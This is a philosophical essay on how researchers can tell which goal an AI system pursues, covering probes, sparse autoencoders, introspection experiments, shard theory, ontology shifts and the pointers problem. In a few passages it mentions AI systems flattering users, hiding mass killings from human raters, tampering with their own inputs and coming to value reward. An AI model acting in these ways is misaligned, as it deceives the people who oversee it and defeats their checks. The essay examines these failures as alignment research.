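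Behavioural tests can show which of two descriptions an AI system acts under if someone can think of a case where the two would lead to different behaviour, and can stage it convincingly. The tests miss differences that nobody has thought of, and those that appear only in situations too dangerous or too rare to stage.

### Reading and changing internal states

Probes can sometimes find a difference before it shows in behaviour. The probes for Othello-GPT could distinguish "the model stores the list of moves" from "the model tracks the board", but only when combined with later interventions, because a powerful probe might have computed the board from a record of the moves. That explanation became much less likely when changing the supposed board representation also changed the model's moves.

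Other descriptions pass the same test. A square might be represented as "black" or as "belonging to the player whose turn it is". Anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out one from the other, so a probe for colour could succeed in either case. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare positions where a black piece belongs to the player about to move with positions where the same piece belongs to the opponent.

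Researchers' labels for internal states can also be too broad. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for the same concept from different kinds of prompt, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The vectors were nearly at right angles, so they had almost nothing in common. A vector that makes a model give opposites may therefore represent something narrower, such as giving opposites when the question is open-ended. Opiełka and colleagues also found a different set of vectors that were more stable across formats.

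It is similarly unclear whether models trained only on text represent things or only words. Williams argues in a 2026 paper (abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page) that the structure of these models' internal states could make those states representations of the real world, but that researchers must first carefully rule out that they represent something more modest.

Goals are harder to probe for than facts because researchers need examples with known answers to train a probe. They can get those answers from an Othello board, but they have no such record of a model's goals, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend the method to goals without independent information about them. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) goes further, arguing that methods for reading beliefs and desires from internal states are too fragile unless researchers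 ground them in behaviour. The Othello experiment partly supports this view, since the change in the model's moves is what made the probes' results convincing.

### Translating activity into words

A probe tests only for what researchers chose in advance, but other tools can produce descriptions that they did not choose. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that re-encodes a model's activity so that only a few of the autoencoder's many units are active at a time, in the hope that each unit will stand for one thing. Chalmers describes Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, in which the largest autoencoder had 34 million units, with around 100 active at once. Just under half of the units seemed to have an interpretable meaning, although Claude did some of the interpreting.

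One unit responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When researchers amplified the unit, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively. But other bridges could also activate the unit, so "Golden Gate Bridge" may not be quite the right description. Another unit was active when the model flattered its users. Chalmers points out that this doesn't show that the model had the goal of flattering anyone, or even the concept of flattery, since people can flatter without thinking of themselves as flatterers. The method is therefore good at suggesting descriptions nobody had considered, but not at showing whether a description captures the model's goal, its belief or just its behavior.

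Goldstein and Levinstein mention a newer tool, the *activation oracle*, developed by Adam Karvonen and colleagues. It is a language model trained to take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it in ordinary language. It has detected misalignment introduced by fine-tuning. In principle, researchers could ask it whether a robot is looking for tape or for damage.

The oracle has a problem like the robot's, however. It learns to translate from examples in which its trainers know the right answer. If "damage" and "tape" were both correct translations in all those examples, its training would not have taught it which to use.

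### Asking the model "Why?"

Anscombe would have begun by asking the agent why it acted, and language models can answer. Many also write out their reasoning before they act, and Chalmers describes this reasoning as already in the right form for a thought log. But it often omits or misrepresents what influenced the answer. A model has learned from human writing how people explain their actions, so it could give a plausible reason whether or not it had access to its own reasons.

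*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to check some of these answers. Anthropic's researchers found the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, injected it into a model while it was doing something else, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. They knew the right answer because they had chosen the concept. The best-performing model, Claude Opus 4.1, noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time.

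Another experiment comes very close to Anscombe's question. The researchers inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually answered that it was an accident, as a person would after a slip of the tongue. But if they had also injected the concept of bread into its activity before the word appeared, it more often accepted the word as intended and gave a reason.

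The visible conversation was the same in both conditions, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its earlier internal state. This resembles practical knowledge, since a bystander with only the text could not have told the conditions apart. But for Anscombe, an agent's knowledge of what she is doing helps to make it the action it is. Here the researchers wrote the word "bread" themselves, and the model's state had no part in producing it, so the model's answer that it had meant to write the word gave a reason for something it had not done.

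Asking a system which description it acts under can, in principle, separate descriptions that no other method can, because the questioner can put any two into words and ask which is right. But an answer from a current model is better treated as a prediction about its behavior. If a talking robot says it is taking a box to the repair desk because the box is damaged, we can test that by handing it an undamaged box with red tape on it and seeing where it goes.

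## Whether the features an AI represents determine its goals

Handing the robot an undamaged box with red tape on it is a useful test only if the robot can tell damage from tape. Suppose its sensors detect colour but not dents. It would pick up the box whatever goal we had intended, and it would be strange to insist that it was looking for damaged boxes. So the features a system represents seem to have some bearing on its goals, but two different claims about this are easy to confuse.

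The *limiting claim* is that a system's goal can be no finer than the features the system represents. The *determining claim* is that those features settle which goal it has. To put this in symbols, let f(x) be the full list of features that the system registers in an outcome x, and let U(x) be how strongly its goal favours that outcome. The limiting claim is then

U(x) = g(f(x)) for some rule g

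so any two outcomes with the same registered features get the same value. The determining claim adds that, once we know f, only one g is possible.

A system that represents "red" and "cross" as separate features can still have red crosses as its goal, because features can be combined. Its goals can be only as specific as the finest distinctions it can make using all its features together.

### The argument for a limit

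The argument for the limiting claim has three premises:

1. A goal guides a system's choices only through differences that the system registers.
2. Goals that agree on every registered feature therefore guide its choices in the same way.
3. Nothing beyond the way a goal guides choices fixes which goal the system has.

Such goals are therefore the same for that system. If a robot detects tape but has no information about when it was applied, then for that robot the goal of carrying taped boxes is the same as the goal of carrying boxes taped before noon.

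This partly answers the worry that we can always get a new goal by adding another detail. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of winning a tennis match and winning it in less than a certain number of minutes. A tennis-playing machine that doesn't track time can't have the second goal, but one with a clock could have either, so this limit on goals rules out only some of the candidates. It also doesn't separate "true" from "what the developers would call true" in a model that has both concepts.

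### Agents that can find out more

The first premise looks weaker when we apply it to an agent that can investigate. A prospector may want gold but be unable to tell it by eye from pyrite (fool's gold), so he picks up both. He then pays someone to test what he has found and throws the pyrite away. He wanted gold, and not just anything shiny and yellow, before he could tell it from pyrite, which is why he paid for the test.

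Agents can also acquire new concepts because of what they want. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) discusses how people choose an *ontology*, the set of categories they use to divide up the world. How good a concept is depends on what somebody wants to do with it. Before synthetic dyes, for example, people got by with fewer words for colours. But what people want also depends on the concepts they have, so they develop the two together, step by step. A dyer who wants her cloth to match may learn to see differences between reds that she used to miss, and then want a particular red.

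We can repair the premise by counting the differences a system would register if its own enquiries succeeded, as well as those it registers now. This changes nothing for a CoinRun agent, because it stops learning when training ends and never sets out to discover anything. For a prospector, or an AI system that runs experiments, the limit becomes much looser. It also becomes harder to apply, because we can't tell from the system's current features what it would do if it learned more.

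### Twin Earth and borrowed meanings

The third premise conflicts with a thought experiment. In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the liquids apart. Oscar, on Earth, has a double on Twin Earth who reaches for a glass whenever Oscar does. Putnam argued that Oscar's word "water" nevertheless refers to H₂O and his double's to XYZ, because each learned the word from the liquid around him. Later philosophers, including Tyler Burge, extended the argument from words to thoughts. If they are right, Oscar wants H₂O and his double wants XYZ, even though their wants guide them in the same way.

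A defender of the third premise can distinguish what guides a want from what would satisfy it. On Putnam's view, if somebody swapped the two men's drinks, neither would get what he wanted, and neither would ever notice. But the same terms guide both men, roughly "the stuff we have at home". If a goal is what a system's choices are directed at *in whatever terms guide those choices*, the two men share a goal, and the third premise is close to true by definition. That protects the argument but makes its conclusion less surprising.

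The difference between the two men could still matter in practice. Suppose both live long enough to learn chemistry and then visit Twin Earth. Oscar tests the local liquid and sends it back, while his double drinks it. To predict this, we would need to know where each came from as well as how he thinks. The same may be true of two identical AI systems that trained in different places and both look for "more of what I met in training".

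Putnam also admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. He thought his word "elm" still meant elms, because he could rely on people who knew the difference. An AI system could borrow a meaning in the same way. Suppose Ann asks a robot to fetch elm firewood. The robot can't tell elm from beech, but its goal is to fetch whatever Ann means by "elm". A second robot's goal is only to fetch logs that look roughly like elm. The two robots bring back the same logs until Ann says that one of the logs is beech. The first robot then returns that log to the pile, but the second has no reason to.

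The first robot has a *deferential* goal, like Christiano's AI that tries to do whatever its operator wants. Its goal depends on a distinction that none of its own features marks. This fits within the looser limit, because the robot registers Ann's correction and acts on it. A robot that could not recognise a correction would not have this goal, whatever label its designers gave it.

Deferring to what a person meant has problems of its own. In the comments on Nate Soares's *Alignment is mostly about making cognition aimable at all* (2023), PabloAMC argues that a goal which refers to what some human meant will probably never be clear-cut and unchanging, since people build such goals out of abstractions that may change. For example, it is unclear whether a larger brain could be a happier one. The robot also needs some way of registering what Ann means, and the same ambiguity can arise there,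 because "what Ann says" and "what Ann would say if she looked closely" may match throughout its training.

### The same features with different goals

The claim that the features an AI represents determine its goals is much easier to refute. The thermostats in a refrigerator and an oven may both register only temperature, yet one keeps it at 4 degrees and the other at 180. A doctor and a poisoner may both attend closely to whether the water is safe, but for opposite purposes.

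A system with two yes-or-no features can distinguish four kinds of outcome, and there are 24 ways to rank these from best to worst, not counting ties. With three features, there are eight kinds of outcome and 40,320 rankings. In Dietrich and List's model, the ranking comes from the weighing relation, which a list of properties doesn't include.

Experimental evidence also counts against the claim that the features an AI represents determine its goals. Brown and Young's maze agents had to deal with the same colours and shapes, but how much an agent valued "red" depended on whether it had trained on a black cross first. Predicting a system's goal therefore requires knowing more than its concepts, and the obvious candidate is its history of rewards.

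### Values that form around active concepts

*Shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, combines the two. A summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as deciding to see the friend or to tell a joke. Those thoughts will then have more influence in similar situations. Pope and Turner call such an influence a *shard*, and they think human values consist of many shards, each active only in some situations.

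On this view, values usually form around things in the learner's picture of the world rather than around reward itself. A baby that enjoys juice comes to want juice, and if it has a concept of juice, it can look for some in the next room. A value could not form this way around a concept that the baby lacked or was not using at the time.

A simple learning rule shows why:

change in a feature's weight = learning rate × activity of the feature × (reward − expected reward)

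If a feature was inactive, its weight stays the same. This rule is far simpler than the training of a modern network, but reinforcement in modern networks also mostly strengthens what the network was already doing.

In a reply to Soares's *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022), Turner compares this with a common hypothesis that human experts are often good at noticing which facts matter, such as a patient's weight, but bad at deciding how much each should count, so a simple formula that uses the same facts can beat them. Turner suggests that an AI system could similarly learn its concepts and skills by imitation, and that reinforcement could then rearrange and reweight them. If so, designers might choose a system's values by ensuring that the right concept is active whenever the system is rewarded. To get an AI that values diamonds, Turner would train it on a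 series of tasks, from walking up to a diamond to winning simulated games of chess, and have it end up near a diamond each time it earned a reward.

Soares objected that several concepts would be active at once, so the system might come to value glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds. The learning rule allows this. Suppose training has given "diamond" and "glittering" a weight of 0.5 each. The system then expects a reward of 1 from a glittering diamond, receives 1, and learns nothing more. If we then show it a glass bead and give no reward, it has expected 0.5, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight of "glittering" falls by 0.05. "Diamond" was inactive and keeps its weight. If we keep alternating beads with diamonds, "glittering" falls towards 0 and "diamond" rises towards 1, but someone has to think of including the beads.

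Turner agrees that it would be hard to get the system to value diamonds properly and that this is a likely way for the plan to fail, but thinks fairly simple measures might prevent it. Turner also asks why the system should value only glitter, rather than both glitter and diamonds. This is a fair question about the system's early behaviour, but it matters less if the system later has to choose which of the two to spend its resources on.

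Soares also expects trouble once a system can reflect on its own values. People who enjoy mocking a rival group may feel slightly uneasy about it, and their enjoyment won't necessarily survive reflection just because it is stronger than the unease. Turner replies that a system that mostly decides based on what leads to more diamonds would reject any change it expected to lead to fewer. Another commenter doubts that the strongest value would win, because the values most closely tied to planning, such as curiosity or a desire for power, would guide most of the reflection. This commenter compares other shards to the urge to eat ice cream on seeing it, which few people would endorse as a moral principle.

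Other objections concern the theory itself. Geoffrey Miller has argued that many human values are highly heritable, which is hard to explain if people learn them all from rewards. Also, as developers train systems on more kinds of task, fewer concepts will correlate with reward in all of them. The concept of reward itself always will, so a system that has this concept might come to value reward after all.

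Researchers also have no agreed way to find a shard in a network. *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, a collection of short research notes, proposes recording how reinforcement changes a model's weights at each step and using a sparse autoencoder to sort the changes into clusters. Each cluster would count as a shard. Nobody had tried this when the note appeared, and storing enough of the changes would take an enormous amount of memory.

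The evidence favours a modest version of the theory. Inoculation prompts change which concepts a request activates without changing the response that is rewarded or imitated. They also change which habits carry over to other situations, as we would expect if learning attaches to active concepts. But to predict which goal a system would learn, we would need to know which concepts were active and how strongly.

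### When a system's concepts change

Even a well-understood goal can become unclear when a system learns something new. In the discussion of Soares's post, Rob Bensinger gives the example of an AI that is trying to make lots of water. It then discovers that water can contain either of two isotopes of hydrogen, the ordinary one (protium) or a heavier one (deuterium). Scientists discovered deuterium only in the early 1930s, and ordinary water contains so little of it that people who wanted a drink had never had to choose between the two isotopes.

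Bensinger describes three things that could happen:

- Part of the AI cares about ordinary water and part about heavy water, and each keeps undoing the other's work.
- The AI reflects, finds that heavy water is what it really likes, and makes nothing else.
- It decides to put 90% of its resources into heavy water and 10% into ordinary water.

He reads Soares as claiming that very capable agents tend to stop behaving in the first way. If one part of an agent controls it on Mondays and Tuesdays and another part controls it the rest of the week, each part has a motive to disable the other. They may instead agree on a compromise and in effect merge.

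In the second case, we could say that the AI has changed its goal, or that it has kept its goal and learned what the goal referred to. Bensinger thinks this distinction may not matter, since the AI makes heavy water either way. He makes a similar suggestion about the third case, where the AI might be unsure what is best or sure that both kinds have some value.

PabloAMC's reply points to a difference in behaviour. An AI that is unsure what its goal means may avoid irreversible steps while it waits to find out. Suppose an AI can fill a tank with 100 tonnes of either heavy water or ordinary water. One version thinks there is a 60% chance that only heavy water counts and a 40% chance that only ordinary water does. Another is certain that a tonne of heavy water is worth 0.6 and a tonne of ordinary water 0.4. In both cases, the designers offer to say next week what they meant.

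| | Heavy water now | Ordinary water now | Wait, then follow the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure which kind counts | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Sure that both count | 60 | 40 | At most 60 |

The two versions would do the same thing if they had to act today, but only the first has a reason to wait. Bensinger's distinction therefore makes a practical difference whenever further information could settle the question.

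The example also makes the limiting claim harder to apply. Before the discovery, the AI had no feature that separated the two kinds of water, so the strict version of the claim implies that there was no fact about which kind it wanted. But the AI may always have been disposed to choose heavy water once it understood the difference. If it would have made that choice however it learned about isotopes, it seems reasonable to say that its goal already favoured heavy water. If the choice would have depended on which textbook it read first, it is better to say that it acquired a new goal.

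Many changes are easier to handle than this one. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong contrasts a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car, with extreme changes of ontology, where it can be very unclear what to do. Changes in people's beliefs vary in the same way. Students don't usually lose their taste in music when they learn quantum mechanics, but someone who stops believing in God may have to rethink a great deal.

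A system may also simplify its values as it learns. *Value systematization* describes this as replacing a set of values with simpler ones that generalise better. It compares the process to *grokking*, in which a network's results on new cases improve sharply long after its results on the training cases have levelled off. An AI that valued water, ice and steam separately might come to value H₂O, a simpler goal that its designers might not recognise.

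### Carrying a goal into a new model

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a mathematical way to preserve an agent's goal when the agent replaces its model of the world. The agent has a utility function U defined on the states of its old model. The method is to look for a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one. The agent can then value a new state s at U(φ(s)), the value of the old state that best matches s.

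To find the map, an algorithm also needs a second map that goes from the old model to the new one. It improves the two together:

1. Take a state in the new model and translate it into the old one.
2. Use the old model to predict what an action would do there, and translate the prediction back.
3. Compare this with the new model's own prediction, and also compare what the agent would see in each case.
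4. Do the same in the other direction, then adjust both maps to make the total mismatch smaller.

In de Blanc's example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at either end, and it wants to be at the right-hand end. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. The best map the algorithm found in ten runs matches each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and splits the new middle place almost equally between two of the old places. The last column of the table applies the same map to a different goal, which is to stand in the third of the four original places.

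| Place in the new model | Matching place in the old model | Value if the goal was the right-hand end | Value if the goal was the third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Second | 0 | 0 |
| Third | Second or third, about equally | 0 | About 0.5 |
| Fourth | Third | 0 | 1 |
| Fifth | Fourth | 1 | 0 |

The first result is what most people would expect. The second also makes sense if the agent wanted to be one step from the right-hand end, but not if it wanted to be two steps from the left. In the old corridor, both descriptions referred to the same place. The map matches places by their distance from the nearer end, so it preserves "one step from the right-hand end" rather than "two steps from the left".

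The method has a similar effect on the AI that makes water. If the old model contains only "water", and ordinary and heavy water both behave as that model predicts, the map will send both to "water" and give both full value. The AI will then remain indifferent between them. This may be the right answer, but it is a substantive one. The designers might have wanted water for people to drink, and heavy water in large amounts is a poor substitute for drinking water.

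De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, becomes impractical for large ones, and assumes that the agent's senses and possible actions stay the same. A designer could instead define the goal entirely in terms of what the agent perceives, since its inputs don't change when its theory does. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, and an agent that cared only about its inputs might tamper with them.

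### Values in somebody else's model

An AI that helps people has to carry over goals from their models of the world, which it can't inspect. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that human values concern the variables in those models. Most of these are *latent variables*, which people infer rather than observe directly. For example, people care about trees and other people's happiness, not the light that reaches their eyes.

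Wentworth points out that people want their friends to be happy, not just to seem happy, so an AI should aim at the facts rather than at anyone's impression of them. If an AI asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds, they will mark down those in which they notice mass graves, and the AI may learn to hide mass killings. But Wentworth also notes that some people want ghosts to be happy, and there are no facts about ghosts for the AI to aim at. The AI may predict badly if it uses a person's model of the world, but its own model may not include the things she values. The *pointers problem* is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in her model.

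Values like these are a harder problem for the third premise. Wentworth values the happiness of people he will never meet or affect, so none of his choices can reveal how much he values it. Premise 3 still holds if we include the choices he would make if he could affect them, but an AI that learns only from what he actually does will miss this value. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, suggests that human values have a rational structure in which some generate others, so an AI could infer a person's values from her other values as well as from her behaviour. If she cares about her neighbours because they can suffer, she presumably cares about strangers too.

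That still leaves the problem of finding the same variable in two models. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when this is guaranteed to be possible. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable things, such as two distant portions of a gas. Each explains the connection between the portions with a latent variable, meaning that the portions are independent given that variable. Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if her variable can be worked out from each portion alone. At equilibrium, temperature meets both conditions, because it can be worked out from either portion, and the portions are independent once it is known.

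The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Given Bob's variable, the portions are independent, so the temperatures we read from them are too. But the two readings always agree, and independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. Bob's variable must therefore determine the temperature. For the converse, Bob can use the complete state of either portion as his variable. Alice's variable has to be a function of Bob's in both cases, so each portion alone must determine it. Wentworth and Lorell show that the result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

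This helps with one of de Blanc's worries. He imagined an agent that wants to keep a room at a certain temperature, defines temperature by the movement of atoms, and then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. If temperature meets the conditions, any new model that explains the same observations must contain temperature in some form.

Many things people value may not meet the conditions. For example, perhaps no single part of someone's life is enough to reveal whether she is happy. Wentworth and Lorell point out that people and neural networks seem to share many concepts in practice. But today's networks learn from text and pictures that people made, so we can't assume a system trained on very different data would share those concepts. Even with a translation between a person's concepts and an AI's, we would still need to know how much the person cares about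 each thing and how to train the AI to care about it.

A guaranteed translation also does not always preserve what a person cared about. Suppose a woman believes that a restless ghost makes her attic creak and her cellar door rattle, and that she can tell from either noise alone when it is restless. An AI that predicts the noises equally well attributes them to the wind. The theorem then guarantees that "the ghost is restless" is a function of the AI's variable, so it might translate as "the wind is strong". An AI that relied on this translation would try to calm the ghost by sheltering the house from the wind.
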